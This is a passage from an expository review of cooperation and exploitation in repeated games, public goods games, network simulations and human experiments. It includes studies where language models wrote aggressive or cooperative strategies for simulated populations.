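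With the tolerant threshold, the group survives a mistake but gives a constant defector 44 tokens in every round. The exploited members may have good reason to keep contributing. A member that stops gets 36 tokens once and then 20 in every later round, because the remaining two stop as well. Continuing earns 24 a round, which is better when δ is above 0.75. One defector can therefore exploit three patient, perfectly rational partners indefinitely, and each member would prefer to be the defector.

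Agents can reach this tolerant threshold without calculating anything. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* describes agents that stop cooperating when cooperating brings them a negative return. In the four-player game, a contributor gets 24 tokens with one defector present and 16 with two, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. An agent that compares its payoff with those 20 tokens will tolerate one defector but not two.

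Both thresholds work worse in larger groups. If 10 percent of a population always defects and groups form at random, 66 percent of groups of four contain no defector, but only 12 percent of groups of 20 do. Mistakes also become more frequent. If each member has a 1 percent chance of making one each round, a group of four goes about 25 rounds before the first mistake, and a group of 20 goes between five and six. A strict threshold would therefore end cooperation almost immediately in most large groups. To avoid this, members would have to tolerate several defectors, who could then exploit them.

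Retaliation is also less precise in a larger group. If the experimenter still multiplies contributions by 1.6 in a group of 20, each contributed token returns only 0.08 to each member. A member that withholds its 20 tokens takes 1.6 tokens from the defector and 1.6 from each of the 18 bystanders, so 95 percent of the damage falls on bystanders, up from two thirds in a group of four. Twelve members must retaliate to push the defector's payoff below the 32 tokens from full cooperation, compared with two in a group of four.

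*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) summarises the earlier models as implying that cooperation among non-relatives is stable only in small groups. These models assume that members can respond to a defector only by withholding their own contributions. Members who can fine or expel the defector do not have to harm the whole group.

### The echo of a mistake

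As mentioned earlier, two tit-for-tat players start to alternate defections after a single accident. Here A defects by mistake in the second round:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | defects (mistake) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| B | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

In round 3, B copies A's mistaken defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 4, they swap roles. Each player alternates between 5 and 0 points, averaging 2.5 per round, until another mistake either restores mutual cooperation or starts mutual defection.

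These shifts eventually make all four combinations of moves equally likely, so the average payoff falls from 3 points towards 2.25. A lower rate of mistakes only delays the fall. If each player makes a mistake in 1 percent of its moves, the expected payoff is 2.58 points in round 50 and 2.38 in round 100.

Generosity ends the echo by making each retaliation less than certain. If both players forgive one defection in three, a mistake leads to a retaliation with probability 2/3, a counter-retaliation with probability 4/9, and so on. On average, each mistake causes 2 further defections (2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + …). At the same error rate of 1 percent, the long-run payoff is about 2.97 points.

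Contrition ends the echo without forgiving deliberate defection. A contrite tit-for-tat player keeps track of who was at fault. If it defected without provocation, it accepts one retaliation and goes on cooperating. In the example, B would still defect in round 3, but both players would cooperate in round 4. Contrition works only if both players agree on what happened. If B mistakes A's cooperation for a defection, B believes its retaliation is justified while A believes it is unprovoked, so neither is contrite.

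### Copying successful defectors

Defection can also spread without any hostility, if agents copy those who earn more or if more successful agents leave more offspring. The standard model is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (2012), in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks*, apply it to a dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. If x is the share of cooperators and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, a cooperator earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx. The equation then becomes

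dx/dt = −cx(1 − x)

Since defectors always earn c more than cooperators, the cooperating share can only fall. The benefit b does not appear in the equation, so making cooperation more valuable does not slow the decline. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias start with 95 percent cooperators, a benefit of 1.8 and a cost of 0.3. Cooperators and defectors are equally common after about 10 units of time, and by time 25 only about 1 percent of the population cooperates. By then the average payoff has fallen from about 1.4 to almost nothing, because few cooperators are left for the defectors to exploit.

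Repeated play allows retaliators to stop this decline, but once they succeed, unconditional cooperators can become common enough for defection to spread again. In a population that contains only tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators and makes no mistakes, everyone cooperates and earns the same. Selection therefore favors neither type, and the share of unconditional cooperators drifts by chance. At the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, if a constant defector appears when this share is above 44 percent, it earns more than anyone else and spreads.

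Mistakes turn this drift into selection for unconditional cooperators. After a mistake, two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other for many rounds, while an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player return to mutual cooperation within two rounds. As long as defectors are absent, agents that never retaliate therefore earn more, and their share grows until a defector can invade. Generous strategies are less vulnerable because they recover from mistakes and still retaliate often enough to make defection unprofitable.

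### Neighbours and networks

The replicator equation assumes that everyone meets everyone. If agents meet and copy only their neighbours, defectors can lose their advantage as they spread. On a square grid where each agent plays its four neighbours, with the same benefit of 1.8 and cost of 0.3, a lone defector among cooperators earns 7.2. Each of its neighbours earns 4.2, so they may copy it. But once defectors fill a large block with a straight edge, a defector on the edge has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.8. The cooperator across from it has three cooperating neighbours and still earns 4.2, so copying now favours cooperation.

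Cameron and Cintrón-Arias use the approximate rule that this protection is strong enough when the ratio b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours. In their example, the ratio was 6 and the simulated networks had 1,000 agents with an average of four neighbours each. At every step, one randomly chosen agent gave up its strategy and copied one from its neighbours, and it was more likely to copy the strategy whose users around it were doing better. After a million steps, the median share of cooperators over 100 runs was 79 percent on a regular network, 68 percent with a tenth of the links rewired at random, and 66 percent with all of them rewired.

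All of these runs used a ratio above the threshold, so they do not test whether cooperation fails below it. Under the rule, cooperators with many contacts are much less protected than those with a few close neighbours. An agent with 50 contacts, for example, would need to give a benefit worth more than 50 times its cost.

Structure has a similar but smaller effect in public goods games. In the usual version on a grid, each agent and its four neighbours form a group of five. A contributed token returns more than one token to its contributor only if the multiplier is above 5, but cooperators can survive at lower values. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives the threshold for their survival as 3.74. At that value, a contributor gets back about 0.75 of each token, nearly twice the 0.4 in the Zurich experiment. Large groups are not always worse for cooperation on a grid. *Group-size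 effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011) found that large groups can tolerate a few defectors, so cooperators and defectors coexist over a wider range of multipliers.

### When hostility to newcomers protects cooperation

In all the cases so far, hostility towards members who did nothing wrong does harm, either as a side effect of deterring defectors or with no benefit at all. *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration*, by Das Bairagya and Chakraborty, describes conditions under which such hostility protects cooperation. Their model is based on *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, an ant species without queens. Small workers do the colony's work and reproduce. Larger ants only reproduce, and they always have more offspring than the workers, so an isolated colony eventually fills with them and dies out. The large ants also move between colonies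 more often, and residents attack immigrants from other colonies.

The model has two colonies. A cooperator earns 1 against a cooperator and −0.01 against a defector, and a defector earns 1.5 and 0. Cooperators leave their colony at rate μC and defectors at rate μD. Residents kill a share h of all immigrants, whether they are cooperators or defectors. If the two colonies have the same composition, arrivals would exactly replace departures without any killing. With killing, each type loses h times its migration rate, so defectors suffer an extra loss of

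ν = h(μD − μC)

This loss must exceed the defectors' payoff advantage. In a colony of cooperators, a rare defector earns 0.5 more than the others, so it cannot spread if ν is above 0.5. In a colony of defectors, a rare cooperator earns 0.01 less than the others, so it can spread, and the colony can escape extinction, if ν is above 0.01. The residents do not need to identify defectors for this to work. But if both types migrate at the same rate, ν is zero and both colonies die out however hostile they are.

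The model can only just explain the observed ants. Their migration rates are on the order of 0.00001 per generation for cooperators and 0.01 for defectors, so even if the ants killed every immigrant, ν would be just below 0.01 and extinction would remain a stable outcome. Hostility can still make survival possible if the colonies start with different sizes and compositions, with one colony supplying cooperators to the other. Defectors would have to migrate about fifty times as often as they do for the colonies to keep them out altogether.

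These ants are more hostile to neighbouring colonies than to distant ones. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty simulated five colonies in a ring, where 10 percent of immigrants came from distant colonies. Colonies that killed 75 percent of neighbouring immigrants and 50 percent of distant ones avoided extinction at lower rates of defector migration than colonies that did the reverse. But because most immigrants were neighbours, the first group killed 72.5 percent of all immigrants and the second killed 52.5 percent. The simulation is therefore evidence that more hostility overall helps colonies avoid extinction, but not that targeting neighbours works better than targeting distant immigrants.

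The favourable result also depends on what the model leaves out. Residents lose nothing by killing an immigrant, and the immigrant's home colony never retaliates, so an attack cannot start a feud. The level of hostility is fixed, so the model does not test whether ants that stopped attacking would do better than their nestmates. It also omits chance events, which matter most when a colony is close to extinction.

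## Simulated populations of programmed and learning agents

The calculations so far cover populations with two or three strategies. A simulation can include dozens of strategies, or let agents revise theirs as they play, so it can show how a defector fares after its victims begin to change strategy or disappear.

### Axelrod's generations

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) described a tournament for which 62 contestants from six countries submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He added a program that moved at random, and every program played every other. Tit for tat won. Only one of the top fifteen programs, HARRINGTON, ever defected first, and it came eighth by exploiting weaker programs.

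Axelrod then simulated a series of generations in which programs that scored above average became more common and no new ones could enter. HARRINGTON grew for roughly the first 200 generations, as did tit for tat. But the programs HARRINGTON exploited scored badly and died out, and its own score fell as they disappeared. By the thousandth generation it was extinct too.

A smaller example shows the timing. Suppose a population starts with 60 percent unconditional cooperators, 30 percent tit-for-tat players and 10 percent constant defectors. They play long games at the standard payoffs with δ = 0.9, and each strategy's share changes in proportion to its score:

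| Generation | Unconditional cooperators | Tit for tat | Constant defectors | Defectors' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 35 |
| 5 | 43% | 29% | 28% | 29 |
| 10 | 20% | 31% | 49% | 19 |
| 15 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 16 |
| 20 | 9% | 83% | 8% | 17 |
| 25 | 9% | 91% | under 1% | 17 |

By generation 5, the defectors no longer average more than the 30 points that mutual cooperation is worth, so they have stopped gaining from exploitation. Their share still grows until generation 12, when it reaches 51 percent, because the unconditional cooperators score even less. Defectors can therefore become more common even when defection no longer scores better than mutual cooperation would.

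A tournament cannot show this decline, because the victims stay in the field no matter how badly they score. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the contest 25,000 times using the surviving code. HARRINGTON cooperated in 80 percent of its moves, less often than any other program in the original top fifteen. It ranked fifth overall and won about 2 percent of the reruns.

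### Two learners

Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a victim's ability to learn can make exploitation permanent rather than end it sooner. In their model, each of two players has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates and another after its partner defects. Both players follow the same learning rule, gradually adjusting these probabilities to raise their own long-run payoff while treating the partner's strategy as fixed. They differ only in their starting probabilities.

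Some pairs end in mutual cooperation and others in mutual defection. At the standard payoffs, there is also a whole range of stable states in which one player earns more than the other. In the most unequal state that the model's equations allow, the players' strategies and payoffs are as follows:

| | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
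| Exploiter | 37.5% | 0% | 3.25 |
| Exploited player | 100% | 56% | 1.17 |

The exploited player accepts this because cooperating in two thirds of rounds earns it 1.17 points a round, the most it can get while the exploiter's strategy stays the same. It would earn 1.125 if it always cooperated, and 1 if it always defected, because the exploiter would then never cooperate. The exploiter has no reason to change either. It cooperates in a quarter of rounds, and cooperating more or less often would lower its payoff. Press and Dyson's extortioner needed a partner that learned while its own strategy stayed fixed, but here both players have finished learning.

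Stable exploitation of this kind requires an offensive dilemma (T − R greater than P − S). The exploiter then has more to gain from defecting than its partner does, because its partner is the more cooperative of the two. When Fujimoto and Kaneko raised R from 3 to 4.5, which reverses the inequality, every pair ended in full cooperation or full defection.

Small differences at the start can determine who exploits whom. In one set of runs with R = 3.25, both players began by cooperating 90 percent of the time after cooperation. The first player forgave 10 percent of defections, and only the second player's initial forgiveness varied:

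| Second player's initial forgiveness | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 10% | Mutual cooperation |
| 25% | First player exploits second |
| 65% | First player exploits second for a time, then both cooperate |
| 70% | Second player exploits first |

At 25 percent, both players first learn to cooperate more, but the second becomes so forgiving that the first can profit by defecting. At 65 percent, the first player exploits the second severely enough that the second learns to retaliate, which restores cooperation. At 70 percent, the second player retaliates so much that the first gives in. Someone who saw only the final state could not tell which player had started out more forgiving.

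### When more information is a disadvantage

In a later model, one learner responds to both players' last moves, while the other responds only to its partner's. Against a partner that never changes its strategy, the better-informed learner eventually earns more. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021), in *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma*, simulated pairs in which both players learn, using 10,000 random starting points. But whenever a pair ended with unequal payoffs, the better-informed learner earned less.

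A learner becomes more generous when it takes its own moves into account. Suppose the exploiter in the earlier example starts to consider its own last move while its partner's strategy stays fixed. Its best response is now to alternate between cooperating and defecting. This raises its own payoff only from 3.25 to 3.33, but raises its partner's from 1.17 to 1.94. When the partner starts learning again, it can take advantage of that generosity.

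In the resulting pattern, the better-informed player always cooperates after defecting against a cooperator, and sometimes cooperates after both have defected. The other player never cooperates after a defection and returns only some of the cooperation it receives. The two strategies keep rising and falling like the numbers of predators and prey. At the centre of this cycle, the exploiting player averages 2.5 points and the other averages 1.

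This does not count as exploitation in the sense used here, although Fujimoto and Kaneko call it that. The 2.5 points are less than the 3 that mutual cooperation would give, and both players would do better by cooperating. In the 2019 model, by contrast, a player that earned 3.25 had no reason to prefer mutual cooperation.

### Fast and slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied a population of 2,500 learning agents. Each had a reciprocity, its chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated, and a forgiveness, its chance of cooperating after its partner defected. Both started at random values. At every step, each agent played all the others, then used gradient ascent to adjust both probabilities in the direction that would raise its own average payoff fastest. The learning rate set how far it moved them. Cooperating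 lowered an agent's payoff by 0.5 and raised its partner's by 1.

When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection, with payoffs close to zero. When learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population reached generous tit for tat. Agents then nearly always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections, so each earned almost 0.5 per round, close to the maximum for the group.

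In this game, cooperating more benefits an agent only if its partner's reciprocity exceeds its partner's forgiveness by more than the ratio of cost to benefit, which is one half here. Few partners meet that condition at the start, so the agents learn to cooperate less, and forgiveness disappears first. If all agents learn at the same rate, reciprocity has also fallen too far by then for cooperation to recover. But if some learn slowly, they still have high reciprocity when most of the others have become defectors. Defectors offer them almost no cooperation to return, so the slow learners have little incentive to become less reciprocal. They lose their forgiveness and end up close to tit for tat. The other agents then do better by cooperating with them, and cooperation spreads.

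Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates partway through, once forgiveness had disappeared. A population that started with varied rates still reached generous tit for tat after its agents switched to equal, sufficiently low rates, and one that started with equal rates still ended in defection after a switch to varied rates. The outcome therefore depended mainly on how much reciprocity had survived the first phase.

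Varied rates also helped populations recover. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations at generous tit for tat in 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with equal rates. The populations with varied rates always returned to high reciprocity, and the others never did. In the main simulation, a few agents began to exploit the others when average forgiveness approached one half. Most of the population became less forgiving in response, and all but one of the exploiters returned to full reciprocity. The last one's exploitation rose and fell as the others adjusted to it, but it did not bring cooperation down.

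Populations can also learn to cooperate without varied learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a little random noise to each update, a population with equal rates approached generous tit for tat, although an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. Equal rates therefore lead a population to defect only when learning is very precise, which seems unlikely in practice.

### Strategies written by language models

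Language models can supply the strategies for such simulations. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o then turned all of them into computer code. The models did not choose moves during play, so the results concern plans made beforehand. (A later section covers live play.)

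Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of prompt. One prompt explained the game, another also had the model criticise and revise its strategy, and a third described a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. Each simulated population had 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. For each 1,000-round match, an agent drew a strategy at random from those written for its attitude. After each set of matches, one randomly chosen agent copied the attitude of another, and was more likely to copy an agent with a higher score. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude.

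Aggressive strategies generally failed to exploit cooperative ones. With GPT-4o and the basic prompt, aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points against cooperative ones, which averaged 1.55. Because the cooperative strategies retaliated, the aggressive ones earned less than the 3 points that cooperative strategies each earned against one another. But against an aggressive partner, an aggressive strategy earned 1.81 and a cooperative one only 1.55, so cooperative agents are at a disadvantage once most of a population is aggressive.

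The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that ended with only aggressive agents. In runs with noise, each intended move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed.

| Model and prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive at start: no noise, noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at start: no noise, noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 14, 16 | 66, 59 |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 19, 28 | 49, 63 |
| GPT-4o, real-world situation | 13, 23 | 35, 60 |
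| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic | 4, 15 | 36, 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 16, 37 | 50, 60 |
| If attitude made no difference | 33, 33 | 67, 67 |

Aggression usually did worse than chance, but noise made it more successful in most cases. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides deliberate defection, because a partner cannot be sure whether a defection was an accident. Their payoffs are also consistent with a simpler explanation, which is that noise made the attitudes' scores more similar, so selection had less effect and most results moved towards what chance would produce. With noise, aggressive strategies scored worse than the alternatives against every type of opponent.

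### Hundreds of users copying success

A second study, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), used larger groups and newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies and then translated their own into code. Again, the models did not act during play. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies from prompts that favoured the group, such as "altruistic", and 512 from prompts that favoured the individual, such as "selfish", making 9,216 across all models and games.

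The three games were a public goods game, a game with a shared resource that could run out, and a collective risk game, in which everyone benefited if at least half the group contributed. Each game lasted 20 rounds. After each round, agents learned how many members had cooperated but not which ones, so they could not retaliate against a particular defector.

The simulated population had 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. Each user compared earnings with a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. A few users switched at random. The table shows averages from the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0 percent) to the highest (100 percent).

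| Game | Users favouring the group: groups of 4, groups of 64 | Welfare: groups of 4, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40%, 11% | 65%, 4% |
| Collective risk | 18%, 9% | 57%, 23% |
| Shared resource | 56%, 19% | 91%, 15% |

Copying successful users led to bad outcomes in all three games when groups were large. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to chance differences between groups. If half of all users favour the group, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users. These users can earn more than most others, who may then copy them. A group of 64 will almost always include selfish users, who benefit from the others' restraint.

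In the public goods game, the incentives also change with group size. Contributions are doubled and shared equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four but only 3 percent in a group of 64. The results therefore do not separate the effect of a larger group from that of a lower return on each contribution.

The models' strategies also differed in ways that copying does not explain. In the shared-resource game, groups of four that used only Gemini's strategies did well whatever the mix of attitudes. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only 50 percent of possible welfare, even when all of them came from prompts that favoured the group. Claude's and GPT's strategies achieved high welfare under the same conditions. A test with only four agents would have missed this serious weakness in Gemini's strategies.

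Restricting who meets whom may make cooperation more stable. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on several kinds of network. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which changed through copying and mutation over 100 generations. Cooperation survived in every language and network. It was highest on networks where a few agents had many links and most had few, and it swung widely when every agent was linked to every other or when all links ran through one central agent. Strategies in Hindi drifted towards defection, and those in French were the most volatile.

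### How the set-up shapes the result

Which strategy wins can depend on which others are entered. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the reruns by Knight and colleagues, and a more elaborate relative of it won 31 percent. They found that tit for tat was hard to beat as long as Axelrod's original entries made up most of the field. But *A new preprint* (2025) reports that when they entered every strategy available in their software, tit for tat did not win, and the best of the original entries came only 16th. Researchers had trained almost all of the top 15 by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

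How agents change strategies matters as much. Wolfe and Plotkin compare their results with earlier simulations that used the same two probabilities but had agents imitate successful strategies. Those populations usually ended in defection, and when random mutations were added, they alternated endlessly between cooperation and defection. Unlike gradient learners, imitators can only adopt strategies that others already use. Willis and colleagues later found that their results also depended on how strongly users favoured successful peers, although larger groups remained more likely to do badly.

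Simulations can therefore show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce exploitation or cooperation, but not how common either is elsewhere. Researchers choose how many defectors there are at the start, which strategies are available and whether new agents can enter. HARRINGTON's decline depended on the last choice, because no new agents replaced its victims. In the three-strategy example above, unconditional cooperators make up 9 percent of the population after the defectors have almost disappeared. If new unconditional cooperators replaced 1 percent of the population each generation, their share would pass 44 percent after about 50 more generations, and a new defector could then spread.

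## Experiments with people

A simulation can show that conditional cooperators would contain a defector, but not whether people behave like conditional cooperators. In Fischbacher and Gächter's public goods experiment in Zurich, 55 percent of participants behaved like conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders. With that mix, contributions fall even if nobody wants to punish anyone.

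### Why contributions decline

Suppose a lone defector shares a group with three people who first contribute all 20 tokens and then match the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each matcher contributes | 20 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Defector gets | 44 | 36 | 30.7 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 23.2 |
| Each matcher gets | 24 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 21.2 | 20.8 | 20.5 |

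Each matcher sees two contributions equal to its own and one of zero, so it cuts its contribution by a third every round. For the first five rounds, the defector's total is higher than it would have been under full cooperation. After ten rounds, the defector has 271 tokens and each matcher has 212, whereas every player would have had 320 under full cooperation. Matching therefore deters a defector that cares about all ten rounds, but if it defects anyway, each matcher loses more than it does.

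Real people match others' contributions less exactly. Only 13 of the 140 participants in Zurich had contribution schedules that fitted perfect matching. Another 12 percent raised their contributions along with the others' up to a point and then lowered them. On average, including the free riders, participants were willing to give about 1 token plus 42.5 percent of the others' average contribution. Contributions would collapse even in a group without free riders if all four members followed that average schedule. Starting from 8 tokens each, they would give 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1 tokens in the next three rounds and end up near 1.7.

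The actual decline was slower. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.64 tokens a round in all six sessions. Participants' forecasts of what the others would give lagged behind actual contributions, because people put more weight on their own previous forecast (0.57) than on what the others had just contributed (0.42).

Contributions fell because most people wanted to give somewhat less than the others, and each round's shortfall lowered the next round's forecasts. Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to test whether the decline came instead from people becoming too pessimistic about others. When simulated players updated their forecasts as the participants had, but matched those forecasts exactly, contributions stayed at their starting level, so pessimism was not the cause.

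This weakens the deterrent in the table above. A defector among perfect matchers ends up with about 20 tokens a round instead of the 32 from full cooperation. Among real people, a defector loses less by defecting because cooperation was going to fall anyway. This also means that falling contributions don't prove that a group contains a defector.

Some of this apparent conditional cooperation may be confusion. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* cites two experiments, from 2010 and 2016, in which people played against computers and nobody else benefited from their contributions. Participants still fell into types such as conditional cooperator. The Zurich participants had to answer ten control questions correctly before they could start, which should have ruled out the crudest misunderstandings, but they could still have lost sight of the payoffs while playing. The 55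 percent is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how many people cooperate conditionally out of concern for fairness. A drop in partners' contributions affects the defector in the same way whether it comes from confusion or from concern for fairness.

A related explanation is that people begin by contributing and gradually learn that they earn more by free riding. James Andreoni's 1988 work is evidence against this, because he found that cooperation resumed when he restarted the game. People who had simply learned to free ride would have had no reason to start contributing again.

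### One bad member

The Zurich experimenters reshuffled the groups at random, so nobody controlled how many free riders a person met. In *One bad apple?*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) assigned people to groups by type. They first asked participants the Zurich questions about how much they would contribute at each level of others' contributions. On a later day they invited back people who had proved selfish or conditionally cooperative and put them into fixed groups of three. The groups covered every mix from three selfish members to three conditional cooperators, and half of the groups knew their own composition.

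Groups with more selfish members earned a smaller share of what full cooperation would have brought them. Part of the loss came from the selfish members' own lower contributions. But conditional cooperators also contributed less with one selfish partner, and less still with two. This would be expected if they match their partners' average contribution. In a group of three, a perfect matcher with one constant defector halves its contribution every round, and one with two constant defectors contributes nothing after the first round.

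Knowing the group's composition made no difference to these results. This is somewhat surprising, because a conditional cooperator who knows that one partner is selfish could ignore that partner and keep cooperating with the other. But the knowledge is hard to use in a public goods game, where players cannot direct a contribution to one partner.

The same arithmetic suggests that a lone defector does less damage per round in a larger group. Among 19 perfect matchers, one defector lowers contributions by only about 5 percent a round. The group therefore cooperates for longer, which gives the defector more time to exploit it. It is unsettled whether larger groups of people cooperate more. *Conditional cooperation and group size* lists half a dozen earlier studies and calls their results mixed.

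Under matching, high and low contributions have equal influence, but people may not respond to them equally. *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?* (Kerr, Rumble and colleagues, 2009) describes evidence that a few uncooperative members influence a group more than the same number of cooperative ones. In the paper's own experiments, the threat of exclusion stopped people from following a few bad examples but failed when there were many, for instance a majority. Kerr and colleagues add that such threats may work better in smaller groups.

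A newcomer can lower cooperation without having defected against anyone in the group. *Group (Re-)formation in Public Good Games* (2016) compared people who had previously played with the same partners and people whose partners had changed every round. The experimenters then mixed the two kinds of people in different proportions to form new groups that stayed together. Groups cooperated significantly less when exactly one member had come from the changing groups, but earlier experience otherwise made no difference to cooperation. It is unclear why one such member would reduce cooperation more than two, and the effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it because it appeared in only one mixture.

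### Copying or retaliating

When people stop cooperating after meeting a defector, they may be retaliating, protecting themselves or following an example. *Contagion and differentiation in unethical behavior* (2009) describes an experiment on cheating that isolates the effect of example. An actor posing as a participant finished a task impossibly fast and left with the maximum reward. The actor had taken nothing from the people who watched, so they had nothing to retaliate for.

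Those people cheated more if the actor appeared to belong to their own group, and less if the actor appeared to be an outsider. So a bad example from within a group can spread defection without any hostility. Retaliation ought to work differently, since a person cheated by an outsider has as much reason to strike back as one cheated by a member of their own group.

*How, when and why bad apples spoil the barrel* (2006), a review of research on work groups, describes a path to hostility that does involve harm. One member withholds effort, is persistently unpleasant or breaks the group's norms. Teammates feel unfairly treated, trust each other less and begin to act defensively. This account is plausible, and it fits the definition of hostility used here better than copying does. But the review builds its model from findings in many settings, and a public goods experiment that records only contributions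 cannot confirm the steps between one member's behavior and the teammates' response.

### Contagion between neighbours

In a group of three or four, everyone meets the defector directly. To test whether defection spreads beyond those who meet the defector, experimenters need a network in which some people are connected to the defector only through others.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, ran public goods games on online networks. Each network had 24 positions, and each player had five neighbours and saw only them, so all positions looked the same to the players. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Every contributed point gave 0.4 points each to the contributor and the five neighbours. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six, where all of a player's neighbours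 were also each other's neighbours, to a random network where few were.

When people filled every position, the shape of the network had no significant effect on contributions. Next, the researchers gave four positions in each network to a computer, chosen so that almost every person had exactly one of them as a neighbour. The computer played either cooperators, which contributed everything in every round, or defectors, which contributed nothing. The researchers didn't tell participants that some neighbours might be programs. In every network, people contributed more with planted cooperators and less with planted defectors, and the two effects were about equally strong.

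Suri and Watts also found that for every point the planted cooperators gave beyond what people in the same positions had given, the other 20 players together contributed 0.8 to 1.4 points more, depending on the network. This is a modest response, roughly a fifth of a point per neighbour. Because the experimenters controlled the planted players, it is clear that their extra giving caused the increase.

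Closely knit neighbourhoods did not protect cooperation, although many simulations had suggested they would. Links among a player's neighbours made the neighbours' contributions more alike, whether those contributions were low, as around a defector, or high, as around a cooperator.

*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people could sometimes change their neighbours. Each session had about 20 players and began with a fifth of all possible links in place, so a typical player started with about four neighbours. In each round, players either cooperated, giving up 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or defected, which changed no one's points. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another. Links never changed in the fixed networks, but in the others the experimenters picked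 10 percent or 30 percent of all pairs after each round and let one member of each pair make or break the link.

Jordan and colleagues estimated how a player's chance of switching depended on the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. Converted into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not), their estimates are:

| Network | Odds that a cooperator switches to defection, if all neighbours defected rather than none | Odds that a defector switches to cooperation, if all neighbours cooperated rather than none |
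|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| Slowly changing | 38 times as high | 4.5 times as high |
| Fast changing | 13 times as high | 4.4 times as high |

Defection was contagious in all three. For a player with four neighbours, having one defecting neighbour instead of none multiplied the odds of switching to defection by 1.8 to 2.5. Cooperation was contagious too, though less so. In the fast-changing networks, cooperation became contagious only from about the fifth round, when players had mostly stopped forming new links. Before that, defectors often switched to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues think they switched to attract new partners.

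A player in this experiment made one choice for all neighbours at once. A cooperator with one defecting neighbour and three cooperating ones could retaliate only by withholding 100 points from each of the four, so three quarters of the damage fell on the neighbours who had cooperated. In the changing networks, players could respond to the defector alone by waiting for a chance to cut the link, but many defected instead. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people have a taste for returning unfair treatment and that waiting to cut a link satisfies it less. Their explanation may be right, but defecting also saved the player 50 points per neighbour, and the experiment did not measure motives.

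The two experiments gave different results on whether defection spreads more easily than cooperation. Suri and Watts found no difference, while Jordan and colleagues estimated a larger effect for defection in every kind of network. Jordan and colleagues also summarise three earlier experiments on fixed networks, in which only defection was contagious. Players in those experiments also saw what their neighbours had earned, which may have discouraged defectors from switching to cooperation. Suri and Watts have the stronger design for measuring contagion, because Jordan and colleagues planted no players, so a neighbour who defects may be reacting to something the player did earlier, or to a third person they both know. Jordan and colleagues looked only at players who had cooperated in the previous round, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

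Cooperation can survive even when defection is contagious. In the fast-changing networks, it remained stable over time because defectors kept switching back to cooperating. It declined in the fixed and slowly changing networks.

### The claim of three steps

In 2010, James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis claimed that cooperative behaviour travels up to three steps, from one person to a second, then a third, then a fourth. They reanalysed an earlier public goods experiment in which every participant joined a new group each round. Someone who met generous partners in one round gave more in later rounds, to people who had never met those partners.

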